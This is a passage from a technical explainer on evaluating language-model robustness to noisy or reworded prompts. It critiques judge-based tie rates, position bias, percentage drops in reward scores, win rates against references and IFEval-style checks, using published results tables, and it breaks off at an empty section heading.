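If all three averages are 0.90, the distance is zero, even though the responses in each set vary. Ordinary variation therefore doesn't count as an effect of the added text, which is an advantage over comparing one response with another. If the average between the sets drops to 0.80, the squared distance is 0.90 + 0.90 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.20. The method requires 60 responses per request.

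Wu, Jiang and Aragam found that stable answers were more likely to be correct. On FActScore, a test of factual claims in longer texts, a correct answer had a higher C3 score than an incorrect one about 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But checking whether repeated answers to the original prompt agreed gave 86%, so the extra sentence added little on that test. On high-school statistics questions, some of which models consistently got wrong, the figure for C3 was only 60%. Stability is even weaker evidence of quality for a travel plan, which has no correct answer.

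A model that ignored its prompt and always wrote the same plan would get a perfect score on any of these measures. *SCORE* (2026), a framework for testing systems that answer questions about natural hazards, addresses this by changing questions in two ways. Paraphrasing a question should preserve the answer's meaning, while changing the hazard or location should produce a different answer. The equivalent test for the travel plan would replace "Hawaii" with "Iceland" and check that the similarity falls sharply. This would catch a model that ignores its prompt, but it wouldn't show whether either plan is good.

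### Asking a judge which response is better

To find out which response is better, the evaluator can show both to a judge and ask for a winner or a tie. The template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation as factors for the judge to consider. Two equally good plans for different islands should then earn a tie instead of a low similarity score.

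TrustGen used this method in February 2025. It added the perturbations described earlier to 400 questions from open-ended datasets, such as the CNN/DailyMail collection of news articles. A language model compared the responses to the clean and noisy versions of each question, and the robustness score was the share of pairs it called a tie. For another 400 questions, from datasets with labels, the score was the share on which the tested model gave the same answer with and without noise.

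| Model | Same answer on labelled tasks | Judged a tie on open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 98.40% | 71.35% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.15% | 66.15% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.63% | 66.15% |
| Deepseek-chat | 97.76% | 58.27% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 88.78% | 52.88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.71% | 51.54% |

Across the ten models with open-ended results, the tie share ranged from 51.54 to 71.35%. TrustGen left out nine other models because their randomness could not be switched off. On the labelled tasks, the scores of all 19 models ranged from 88.78 to 99.36%. TrustGen concluded that models are more robust on labelled tasks than on open-ended ones, and it averaged the two scores to give each model an overall score.

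### Why the two percentages are not comparable

The labelled score measures invariance, while the tie share measures whether a judge considered two texts equally good. On a yes-or-no question, even a model that guesses at random will repeat its answer half the time. Two long responses can differ in many more ways, and a judge looking for the better one can base its choice on any of those differences.

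The share of ties also depends heavily on how the evaluator asks for a verdict. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 first scored responses separately from 0 to 100, and about 67% of the pairs had equal scores. GPT-5 then compared pairs of responses directly and could answer A, B or tie. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were equal but the study's reference ranking ranked one response higher. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, and its choice matched the reference ranking 78.5% of the time.

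So the same judge can rate the same responses as equal or unequal depending on the format of the question. If TrustGen had used a judge or prompt that produced fewer ties, every model would have looked less robust, even with identical responses. Noise may do more damage to open-ended responses, but the gap between 66% on open-ended tasks and 96% on labelled tasks isn't evidence that it does. The average of the two scores has no clear meaning. Comparing models within the tie column is more reasonable, because the same judge assessed them all.

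TrustGen ran a similar test on ten models that can read images. When the models wrote captions, the judge called 9.44 to 51.90% of the caption pairs a tie. On questions about images with known answers, the models' answers stayed the same 82.25 to 97.50% of the time. TrustGen again took this as a sign that noise has a larger effect on open-ended tasks. But the lowest tie rate, for Llama-3.2-11B-V, shows only that the judge picked a winner in about 90% of cases, and the winner may often have been the caption from the noisy input.

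In the caption test, some of the noise also changed the request. The image perturbations included mirror flips and quarter turns. If a dog stands to the left of a tree, an accurate caption for the mirrored picture should put the dog on the right. A judge that checks both captions against the original picture would count this as an error.

### Reporting wins, ties and losses

The share of ties doesn't show which response won the other comparisons. Suppose a judge compares each model's clean-prompt and noisy-prompt responses, and two models both tie on 65% of prompts. The models could still differ in how often the clean-prompt response wins the other 35%.

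| | Noisy-prompt response better | Tie | Noisy-prompt response worse | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 65% | 30% | −25 points |
| Model B | 17.5% | 65% | 17.5% | 0 points |

TrustGen's formula gives both models a robustness score of 65%. But noise seems to have harmed Model A, whose responses to noisy prompts lost six times as often as they won. Model B's responses to noisy prompts won as often as they lost, which is what ordinary variation would produce. In TrustGen's results, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-3.5-turbo had the same tie share, which alone doesn't show whether noise harmed them equally.

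TrustGen separately charted how often each side won and found that noise sometimes improved responses, but clean responses generally did better. These win rates are better evidence of harm than the share of ties, so they should be part of the main score. An evaluator can report the percentages of wins, losses and ties. If a single number is necessary, wins minus losses still shows which side did better. Counting each tie as half a win does too, and gives the noisy-prompt responses 37.5% for Model A and 50% for Model B, where 50% means that neither side had an advantage.

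Even with the full breakdown, Model B's even split could also arise if noise badly damaged some responses and happened to improve just as many others. The breakdown also doesn't show how serious each loss is, so a plan that omits a restaurant tip counts the same as one that sends the traveller to the wrong island. The evaluator can ask the judge to separate slight losses from serious ones, or read a sample of the losses.

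### Position bias and order swapping

A judge's verdict can depend on which response comes first. This is called position bias, and it matters here because an evaluator's script can easily put the clean response first every time. Suppose the two responses in each of 100 pairs are equally good, but the judge picks the first response in 60 pairs and the second in 40. If the clean response always comes first, it wins 60 to 40, and noise appears to cause a 20-point gap even though it did no harm.

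Choosing the order at random for each pair would bring the expected result back to 50–50. This needs only one call to the judge per pair, but individual verdicts may still be wrong. Order swapping is more thorough. The judge compares every pair twice, once in each order, and the evaluator then has to combine the two verdicts.

| Verdict with the clean response first | Verdict with the noisy-prompt response first | Combined result |
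|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean wins |
| Noisy-prompt | Noisy-prompt | Noisy-prompt wins |
| Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Clean | Noisy-prompt | Usually a tie, because the judge picked the first position twice |
| Noisy-prompt | Clean | Usually a tie, because the judge picked the second position twice |
| Clean | Tie | A tie under a strict rule, a narrow clean win under a looser one |

The baseline method in *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) records any two different verdicts as a tie. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) requires the judge to choose a winner each time, so a tie arises only when the two orders produce different winners.

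These rules are sensible for finding a winner, but they can inflate the score when the share of ties is used to measure robustness. A judge that always picked the first response would contradict itself on every pair when the order is swapped. Each contradiction would count as a tie, so every model would appear 100% robust. A weaker bias inflates the score less, and judges differ in how often they contradict themselves. Evaluators should therefore report contradictions separately from ties that the judge declared in both orders, because only the declared ties are evidence that the two responses were equally good.

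Some contradictions still contain information about which response is better. If the judge is a model that reveals the probability of each verdict, the evaluator can add the probabilities from the two orders, as *TrustJudge* proposes, and choose the verdict with the highest total. Suppose the judge gives these probabilities for one pair:

| | Clean better | Tie | Noisy-prompt better |
|---|---|---|---|
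| Clean response first | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Noisy-prompt response first | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The most likely verdicts contradict each other, so the result is a tie under the strict rule. The totals favour the clean response by 0.15. To avoid overinterpreting small differences, Wang, Song and colleagues also let the evaluator set a tolerance and treat any smaller gap as a tie. A tolerance of 0.20 would turn this win for the clean response into a tie. They recommend a small tolerance, but the choice changes the share of ties, so the evaluator should fix it before looking at the results and use the same value for every model.

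Ties cause a further problem when a test has several levels of noise. A judge may rate the response to a clean prompt equal to the response to a lightly misspelled one, and rate the lightly and heavily misspelled prompts' responses equal, but still prefer the clean prompt's response to the heavily misspelled prompt's. Wang, Song and colleagues treat this pattern as a contradiction and found that ties accounted for most of the contradictions in their pairwise tests. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, their methods reduced the share of response sets containing a contradiction from 15.22% to 4.40%. But the pattern isn't always a mistake, because two losses too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. The evaluator should compare the responses at each noise level directly with the clean prompt's response, since a chain of ties between neighbouring levels can hide a real decline.

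## Scoring each response separately

A verdict on two responses applies only to that pair. To compare several models at several noise levels, an evaluator can instead score each response separately and measure how far each model's average score falls when its prompts are noisy. The score can be a reward model's output, a grade from a prompted judge, or how often the response beats a fixed reference. These averages are easy to calculate, but the size of the fall can depend on where the scale starts.

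### How TREvaL works

Wang and colleagues introduced TREvaL in September 2023. They took about 5,600 questions from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, ignored the answer labels, and looked for 1,000 questions without short factual answers. To find them, they had a chat model called Beaver-7B answer every question and ranked the questions by answer length. This filter was imperfect, since one printed example describes a mathematician who died in 1131 and presumably has one right answer.

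Each question got nine noisy versions, one for each combination of three perturbations (misspellings, swapped words and synonyms) and three levels. Seven models answered the clean and noisy prompts. The Beaver-7B reward model then scored each response for helpfulness, reading it beside the prompt that had produced it, and a companion "cost model" scored it for harm. Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100, averaged them, and calculated

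drop = (clean score − noisy score) ÷ clean score

They argued that the scores themselves reflect how good a model is, and that only the drop reflects its robustness.

Three of the models come from successive stages of training. Llama-7B has learned only to continue text. Alpaca-7B is Llama-7B after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. Beaver-7B is Alpaca-7B after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write responses that a reward model scores highly. The other four are Llama 2 models, whose "chat" versions have had both kinds of fine-tuning. The last column of the table gives the average loss in points, calculated from the published scores.

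| Model | Clean helpfulness score | Average drop | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 22.6 | 7.81% | 1.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | 37.2 | 7.80% | 2.9 |
| Beaver-7B | 43.2 | 10.98% | 4.7 |
| Llama2-7B | 50.2 | 4.89% | 2.4 |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 60.8 | 5.41% | 3.3 |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 62.5 | 6.26% | 3.9 |
| Llama2-chat-70B | 63.6 | 5.02% | 3.2 |

Misspellings lowered scores the most. At the highest level, they reduced Beaver's score by 34.3%, compared with 11.1% for swapped words and 6.7% for synonyms. Wang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning makes models less robust, and they kept this claim in the 2025 journal version. In the first family, only the RLHF stage supports the claim, because Llama and Alpaca had almost the same percentage drop.

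### Why a reward score has no fixed zero

The claim depends on dividing by the clean score, which makes sense only if a score of zero means "no quality at all". As the first section explained, reward-model training doesn't give zero that meaning, because the preference formula uses only the gap between two scores. In symbols, the formula is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses to it, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). Now add to every score an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt:

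σ([r(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + f(x)]) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The added amount cancels, so the two sets of scores predict the same preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model, states this as a lemma and describes it as a well-known problem. *BeaverTails* (2023), the project that released TREvaL's judges, trained its reward model with a loss that contains only the difference between two scores, so f(x) does not affect the loss.

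If f(x) is the same for every prompt, it moves the zero point and changes every percentage drop. If it varies between prompts, it also makes scores under different prompts incomparable. A noisy prompt is a different prompt, x′, so the measured loss includes f(x) − f(x′). For example, a reward model could score every response five points lower whenever the prompt contained typos and still predict the preferences in its training data equally well. A finished reward model has a particular zero point, but fitting those preferences didn't determine it.

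TREvaL's own examples show that useless responses can score well above zero, and that one can score almost twice as much as another. One noisy prompt asked for "five toos of security anagent t vrome cmutr crime?", and Beaver replied that a game of croquet uses nine hoops. The reward model gave this reply 26.7, more than Llama-7B's average for clean prompts. Beaver answered a badly misspelled version of the Veronica question by asking about the saying "a picture is worth a thousand words", and that response scored 13.9.

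Developers can choose the zero point. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers shifted all the scores so that responses written by people averaged zero. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) adds a training penalty proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in a pair. Scores of 8 and 6 get a large penalty because they sum to 14, while scores of 1 and −1 have the same gap but get no penalty. This puts zero roughly midway between a preferred and a rejected response. A score of zero doesn't mean that a response is worthless under either method, so neither method justifies reporting a drop in score as a percentage.

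Comparing responses to different prompts during training could solve part of the problem. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. When the prompts differ, f(x) and f(x′) cancel only if they are equal, so the training data would help determine their difference. Annotators would need a clear idea of what makes a travel plan better than an answer about computer crime. Even then, adding the same constant to every score would leave every comparison unchanged, so percentages would remain arbitrary.

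The cost model is different because its developers also trained it to give positive scores to unsafe text and negative scores to safe text. Zero on the original scale therefore separates safe from unsafe, although rescaling the scores to 0–100 hides this boundary. Counting how many responses cross it when the prompt is noisy would be more informative than calculating a percentage change in cost.

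### Moving the zero reverses the result

Beaver's drop at the highest level of misspelling was slightly larger than Llama's. Subtracting 10 from every score, which changes none of the predicted preferences, makes Llama's drop the larger one.

| | Clean score | Noisy score | Points lost | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B, published scores | 43.2 | 28.4 | 14.8 | 34.3% |
| Llama-7B, published scores | 22.6 | 15.7 | 6.9 | 30.5% |
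| Beaver-7B, minus 10 | 33.2 | 18.4 | 14.8 | 44.6% |
| Llama-7B, minus 10 | 12.6 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 54.8% |

The same happens to the average over all nine kinds of noise. After subtracting 10, the average drop is 14.3% for Beaver and 14.0% for Llama. After subtracting 15, it is 16.8% for Beaver and 23.2% for Llama. A reader who saw only the results after subtracting 15 would conclude that fine-tuning had made the model more robust.

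### Does fine-tuning make models less robust?

The number of points lost doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is, and it supports Wang and colleagues better than the percentages do. With the heaviest misspelling, Beaver lost 14.8 points and Llama 6.9. Both losses may include an effect of the noisy prompt on the scores, f(x) − f(x′), but it is the same for both models because they answered the same prompts and had the same judge. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels this effect, so the difference of 7.9 points doesn't depend on f. The Llama 2 chat model also lost more points on average than its untuned version.

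But a larger loss doesn't necessarily mean a model is more fragile. Llama-7B's responses to clean prompts were so poor that its score had little room to fall. With heavily misspelled prompts, Beaver still scored higher, at 28.4 to Llama's 15.7. Fine-tuning from Llama to Beaver added 20.6 points with clean prompts and 12.7 with heavily misspelled ones. In the Llama 2 family, it added 10.6 and 3.6. These figures fit a weaker claim, that fine-tuning helps less when a prompt is very noisy than when it is clean.

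The pattern also depends on the amount of noise. At the lowest noise level, Llama2-chat-7B lost an average of 1.1 points and the untuned Llama2-7B lost 1.4. Most of the evidence against fine-tuning therefore comes from heavier noise, such as "wuhitatf isop the", which few people would send.

The choice of questions may also have put Beaver at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues picked questions that drew long answers from Beaver when the prompt was clean. If the reward model prefers longer answers, Beaver would start with a high score on these questions. Some of those answers may have been long by chance, in which case a second attempt would tend to be shorter even without typos. Beaver's clean answer about tools against computer crime had a full explanation for each item and scored 91.7. After a perturbation changed the word order, Beaver gave five sensible one-line measures and scored 40.8.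 Llama and Alpaca did not have this disadvantage, because nobody chose the questions by the length of their answers. It would be fairer to choose questions by reading them or by using a model outside the test.

The judge was also closely related to the models. BeaverTails built its reward model from Alpaca-7B, and *Safe RLHF* (2023) lists reward models for three successive rounds of Beaver's training. Beaver therefore learned to write responses that a reward model of this kind scores highly. This may have raised its score on clean prompts by more than its quality improved, and typos may have reduced that advantage by making the prompts unlike those in training. Scoring the responses with an unrelated reward model would help test this.

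Comparisons between the two families are weaker still. Wang and colleagues gave the Llama 2 models a simpler prompt format because the models sometimes confused the roles of user and assistant in the original one. For one clean question about the "rainbow bridge", changing the format alone raised the score of Llama2-chat-7B's response from 52.3 to 73, a larger change than most of the noise caused. Wang and colleagues also supported their claim by disturbing the models' internal parameters and plotting the effect. But that tests damage to the model, and a model that handles such damage badly could still handle typos well.

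Zhao and colleagues tested a similar claim in 2025 using tasks with labels, where the score has a real zero. They compared untuned models with instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow requests. The tuned versions were more accurate, but in many cases they lost at least as many points as the untuned ones. On a multilingual test of school mathematics, for example, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 when there were 40 typos per 100 words. Zhao and colleagues concluded that tuning doesn't improve robustness, which is a more cautious claim than saying it reduces robustness.

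### Asking a judge for a grade

A prompted judge can grade responses on a written scale, such as 1 for a useless response and 5 for an excellent one. The scale's descriptions stay the same for every prompt, so grades for different prompts are meant to be comparable. But Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) note in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that grading responses separately may be less suitable for telling models apart than comparing them directly, and that grades are more sensitive to a change of judge or wording.

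Liu and colleagues used grades in their April 2026 study of typos and second-language English. They tested ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two small open models on clean prompts, on the same prompts in beginners' English modelled on speakers of eight first languages, on prompts with typos, and on prompts with both. The typo rates were 10, 40 and 70 per 100 words. Three of the six benchmarks had labels, and GPT-4o judged the responses on two others, MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm. Liu and colleagues reported each loss as the clean score minus the noisy score, without normalizing it.

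GPT-4o graded responses to MT-Bench's multi-turn conversations for helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity. The table shows the average grades, with typos at the highest rate.

| Model | Clean | Beginners' English | Typos | Loss from beginners' English | Loss from typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 4.403 | 3.933 | 4.179 | 0.470 | 0.224 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.111 | 3.920 | 3.869 | 0.190 | 0.241 |
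| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.664 | 3.372 | 3.144 | 0.292 | 0.519 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.540 | 3.241 | 3.072 | 0.299 | 0.468 |

Typos lowered the scores of the two small models about twice as much as those of the two large ones. ChatGPT-5.2's score fell the least with typos but the most with beginners' English, so being robust to one kind of noise didn't mean being robust to the other.

The effect of combining them also differed between models. Liu and colleagues calculated

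interaction = (loss from beginners' English + loss from typos) − loss from both together

A positive interaction means that the two together do less harm than the separate losses would suggest, and a negative one means they do more. Averaged over languages and typo rates, the interaction was +0.123 for Qwen2.5-7B, −0.028 for Llama-3-8B, −0.149 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and −0.208 for ChatGPT-5.2. On the labelled MMLU questions, the combined loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses for all four models, though only slightly for two of them.

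When prompts combined beginners' English with heavy typos, the average losses in helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity were all between 0.745 and 0.770. Liu and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that noise lowers overall quality, perhaps because the models understand the prompt less well. The judge may also have formed one overall impression and used it for all four grades. A model that misread a request could still write a clear response to the wrong question, so a separate clarity grade should sometimes stay high while correctness falls. An evaluator could check this by giving the judge only one quality to grade at a time.

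Liu and colleagues don't state the grading scale. ChatGPT-5.2's loss of 0.224 would be about 6% of the range on a scale from 1 to 5, but about 2% on a scale from 1 to 10. A published grade should come with its scale and the instructions given to the judge.

### Win rates against a fixed reference

For AlpacaFarm, a set of requests with example answers, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each response with the example answer. The score is the share of comparisons that the model won, counting each tie as half a win. GPT-4o judged the responses to the clean and noisy prompts separately against the same example answer, rather than against each other as in the previous section.

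Win rates understate the effect of noise on models that are far ahead of the reference or far behind it. A response that scores three points above the reference wins 95% of the time under the preference formula. If noise lowers its score by one point, it wins 88% of the time, a drop of 7 percentage points. The same one-point loss takes a response that was equal to the reference from 50% to 27%, a drop of 23 percentage points.

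Solving the formula for the lead gives a rough correction. The implied lead is the natural logarithm of (win rate ÷ (1 − win rate)). The last column below shows how much of this lead each model lost at the highest typo rate.

| Model | Clean win rate | Win rate with typos | Loss in percentage points | Loss in implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 91.4% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.2% | 71.1% | 8.1 | 0.4 |
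| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 39.4% | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.9% | 56.4% | 11.5 | 0.5 |

ChatGPT-5.2 lost about a sixth as much as Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points, but about half as much in implied lead. The conversion to implied lead is approximate because it treats an average over many requests as if every response had the same lead. Still, it shows that a strong model can look steadier than it is when the reference is weak.

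The AlpacaFarm results also disagree with those from MT-Bench. Qwen2.5-7B lost the most to typos on MT-Bench, but on AlpacaFarm it lost less than DeepSeek-V3.2 or Llama-3-8B. Typos hurt DeepSeek-V3.2 more than beginners' English did on MT-Bench, but slightly less on AlpacaFarm. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow the instructions, typos hurt all four models more than beginners' English did. On AlpacaFarm, the loss from combining typos with beginners' English was slightly larger than the sum of the separate losses. Beginners' English modelled on Arabic and Spanish consistently did more harm than that modelled on French on the labelled tests, but this ordering mostly disappeared on the open-ended tests.

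Liu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of noise may disrupt different parts of writing a response. The requests and scoring methods also differed, so some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Scoring the same responses with both methods would show how much comes from the scoring. For example, an evaluator could have GPT-4o grade the AlpacaFarm responses and see whether Qwen2.5-7B still did better than DeepSeek-V3.2.

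Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied how much the choice of reference matters by using each of 22 models as the reference on 750 requests. They compared the resulting rankings with those from comparing every pair of models. The strongest and weakest models made the worst references. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, so comparisons with o3 on those requests could not distinguish the other models. The researchers who shifted their reward scores in 2022 also measured win rates, and chose a reference model near the middle of their group.

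In a robustness test, a request is uninformative if the responses to the clean and noisy prompts get the same verdict against the reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many requests are needed to compare two models, and the same calculation applies here. If the clean response does better on 55% of the informative requests, an evaluator needs 617 informative requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If 55% of all requests are uninformative, as with o3, the evaluator needs 1,372 requests in total. If the clean response instead does better on 70% of the informative requests, a total of 83 is enough.

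They recommend using a natural baseline when there is one, and a robustness test has an obvious one in the model's own response to the clean prompt. Comparing the noisy-prompt response directly with the clean one also avoids a problem that *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C but still prefer C to A, so a ranking can change with the choice of reference. A noisy-prompt response might therefore beat a reference that the clean response loses to, even though the judge would choose the clean response if it saw both. A fixed reference is still useful for putting several models on one scale, since comparing each model with itself doesn't show which model writes better responses.

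### When to report points and when to report percentages

A percentage drop makes sense only when the scale has a real zero. Accuracy has one, because a model can get no questions right, and so does the share of instructions that a model follows. Even on these scales, measuring the drop in points can support a different conclusion from measuring it as a percentage. Zhao and colleagues found that ten typos per 100 words lowered the average score of the small Gemma models by 9.9%, to 21.46, and that of the large ones by 3.7%, to 59.11. They concluded that larger models are more robust. But those percentages imply losses of about 2.4 and 2.3 points, so measured in points, the two groups were about equally robust.

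For reward scores and grades, evaluators should report the loss in points, because a percentage depends on where the scale starts. A fall from 4 to 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 is a 25% drop. If the same five grades ran from 0 to 4, the same fall would be from 3 to 2, or 33%. With a reward model, evaluators can also score both responses with the clean prompt. Then f(x) cancels and the typos can't affect the score directly, which helps to distinguish a worse response from a judge influenced by the typos. If both scores are in the reward model's original units, the preference formula converts the gap between them into the predicted chance that people would prefer the response to the clean prompt.

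Win rates have a real zero, but how close a model comes to it depends on the reference, so it is safer to report the loss in percentage points here too. The clean win rate should appear beside the loss, because a fall from 92% to 91% does not show how much the responses changed.

Dividing one loss by another is valid on any of these scales, because moving the zero point changes neither loss. Liu and colleagues report such a ratio for ChatGPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, where the loss from beginners' English was 2.10 times the loss from heavy typos. The ratio becomes unstable when the loss being divided by is close to zero. On AlpacaFarm the ratio was 7.38, but the loss from typos was only 0.9 percentage points, and a loss of 1.8 points would have halved the ratio.

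## Checking parts of a response by program or rubric

A travel plan has no answer key, but an evaluator can still get something like a ground-truth label for parts of it. If the prompt asks for at most 300 words, a program can count the words and mark the response right or wrong on that requirement. Other requirements, such as suiting a toddler, need a judge, but the evaluator can write them as yes-or-no questions before seeing any responses.

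### How IFEval works

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used test based on verifiable instructions, which a simple program can check. Examples are "use at least 400 words", "use no commas" and "end with this exact phrase". Zhou and colleagues wrote checks for 25 types of instruction. They created 541 prompts by adding one to three of these instructions to a basic request, using a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then editing every prompt by hand.

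The stricter of two accuracy scores counts a prompt as passed only if the response follows all its instructions, while the other counts each instruction separately. In 2023, GPT-4 passed 76.9% of prompts and followed 83.6% of instructions.

Each score also has a strict and a loose version. The loose version repeats the check after removing the first line, the last line, the asterisks used for bold text, or any combination of these, and accepts the response if any version of the text passes. This helps with noisy prompts because a model may begin with a line such as "I assume you mean Hawaii". If the prompt asked for lower-case letters only, that line makes the response fail the strict check but not the loose one. The loose check can also be wrong, since removing a line can bring an overlong response under its word limit, so an evaluator should report both scores.

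### IFEval scores with typos

Liu and colleagues included IFEval in their April 2026 study. The table shows scores for clean prompts and for prompts with 70 typos per 100 words.

| Model | Clean | Typos | Loss in percentage points | Loss as a share of the clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 52.9% | 25.5 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.7% | 55.5% | 19.2 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 43.4% | 13.3 | 23% |
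| Llama-3-8B | 56.0% | 37.7% | 18.3 | 33% |

ChatGPT-5.2 lost the most points here, although the same rate of typos lowered its AlpacaFarm win rate by only 0.9 points. It was far ahead of the reference on AlpacaFarm, which may explain some of the difference. Typos may also obscure exact instructions more easily than the gist of a request. A model can write a good blog post from a garbled prompt without working out that the post should have four paragraphs. But the checking program may also account for some of the lost points.

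### When a typo lands in a required word

Suppose the clean prompt asks for a Hawaii travel plan that includes the word "snorkel", and a typo changes that word to "snorekl". The program still checks the response for "snorkel".

| Word in the response | Result if the program looks for "snorkel" | Result if it looks for "snorekl" |
|---|---|---|
| "snorkel" | Pass | Fail |
| "snorekl" | Fail | Pass |
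| Neither | Fail | Fail |

A model that copies the prompt's misspelling fails, even if the rest of its plan is excellent. Most users would prefer the corrected word in this case. But if the instruction is to end with an exact phrase that contains a typo, copying the typo is the more literal way to obey. The problem is worst when the model must repeat the request unchanged before answering it. The program compares the copy with the clean text, so a typo anywhere in the request makes a perfect copy fail.

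In nine of IFEval's 25 instruction types, the program looks for specific text, such as keywords, forbidden words, section labels or closing phrases. MulTypo doesn't alter numbers, so the 400 in "at least 400 words" stays intact. But Liu and colleagues kept the scoring rules fixed and don't describe protecting required words from typos. At their highest typo rate, a long required word would usually contain a typo, so some of the losses in the table may come from models copying misspelled words from the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost only 0.6 points when the prompts were in beginners' English, compared with 19.2 for typos. This fits the idea that misspelled words caused much of its loss from typos, but the typos may also have made the instructions harder to understand.

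Even the clean prompts contain clashes like this. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrected an IFEval prompt that asked for itineraries for India and China separated by "exactly 6" asterisks but showed seven. Five other prompts contradicted the program's settings. One of them asked for the letter "o" at least six times, while the program required fewer than six.

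An evaluator can avoid most clashes by keeping required words free of typos. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), which studies personas rather than typos, adds the same checkable instructions to prompts with and without a persona. An evaluator could adapt this design by putting typos in the travel request and then adding a clean sentence asking for four paragraphs. This shows whether noise elsewhere in the prompt makes the model neglect a clear instruction. It can't show whether the model understands a misspelled instruction, so a second test should put typos in that sentence but leave the words the program checks for intact.

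Before running the test, an evaluator can also look for mismatches between the prompt and the code that checks the response. Dong and colleagues gave this task to GPT-5-mini, which caught 2,997 of 3,000 faults that they had deliberately introduced. An evaluator could use the same method on noisy prompts, though typos may produce different faults from the ones in that trial.

### Changing the request instead of adding noise

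Adding noise to a prompt doesn't change the requirement, so the program's check also stays the same, apart from any allowance for misspelled words. Some robustness tests change the requirement itself. In *LANTERN*, published in September 2026, Kodavali and Singh changed IFEval's instructions and their checking functions together. In a prompt for a Japan itinerary in a Shakespearean style, they replaced a ban on commas with a ban on semicolons, and the new program checked for semicolons.

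*LANTERN* tested twelve open models with up to 14 billion parameters, and performance fell by an average of 2.85%. Llama models fell by about 4% on average, and instruction-tuned models were steadier than untuned ones. These results don't measure the effect of typos, which *LANTERN* added only to its multiple-choice questions. The changes can also make a task easier or harder. Most writers would find it easier to avoid semicolons than commas, so a model could score higher on the changed prompt without being more robust. One printed sample is impossible to satisfy because it asks for all lower-case letters and then forbids them.

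Changing the requirement is a good way to test whether a model has only learned IFEval's usual instructions. Dong and colleagues built a larger test, IFEval++, which adds nine variants of each original prompt. Three use different wording, three add a harmless extra instruction, and three change the requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit for a group only if it passes all ten prompts. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the groups.

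Much of that gap comes from the scoring rule, which requires a model to pass all ten prompts in a group. If a model had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰). GPT-5 did better, at 78.4%, presumably because its failures clustered in the same groups. Its lower score on groups therefore doesn't show that the new prompts were harder than the originals. Random variation between answers to the same prompt also lowers the score. When Llama-3.3-70B answered each original prompt ten times with randomness switched on, it passed all ten times on 85.6% of prompts, compared with 71.0% for the groups of different prompts.

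Rewording a prompt changes it more than adding noise does, but the requirement and the program that checks it stay the same. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) used several wordings to ask for answers of an exact length. The table shows how often nine models complied, where N is the number of words.

| Instruction | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
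| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

The most awkward wording lowered scores by 21 points without any typos, which is within the range of losses Liu and colleagues found with heavy typos. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it shows why a test of noise shouldn't also reword the instruction. Wording can also change which model looks best. In a related test of eleven models, Zhan and colleagues replaced the plain instruction with "Use no word count except N". This reversed the order of 24.1% of untied model pairs, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth. An evaluator who uses only one wording of each instruction can't tell whether a ranking under noise would hold for another wording.

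### What the program doesn't check

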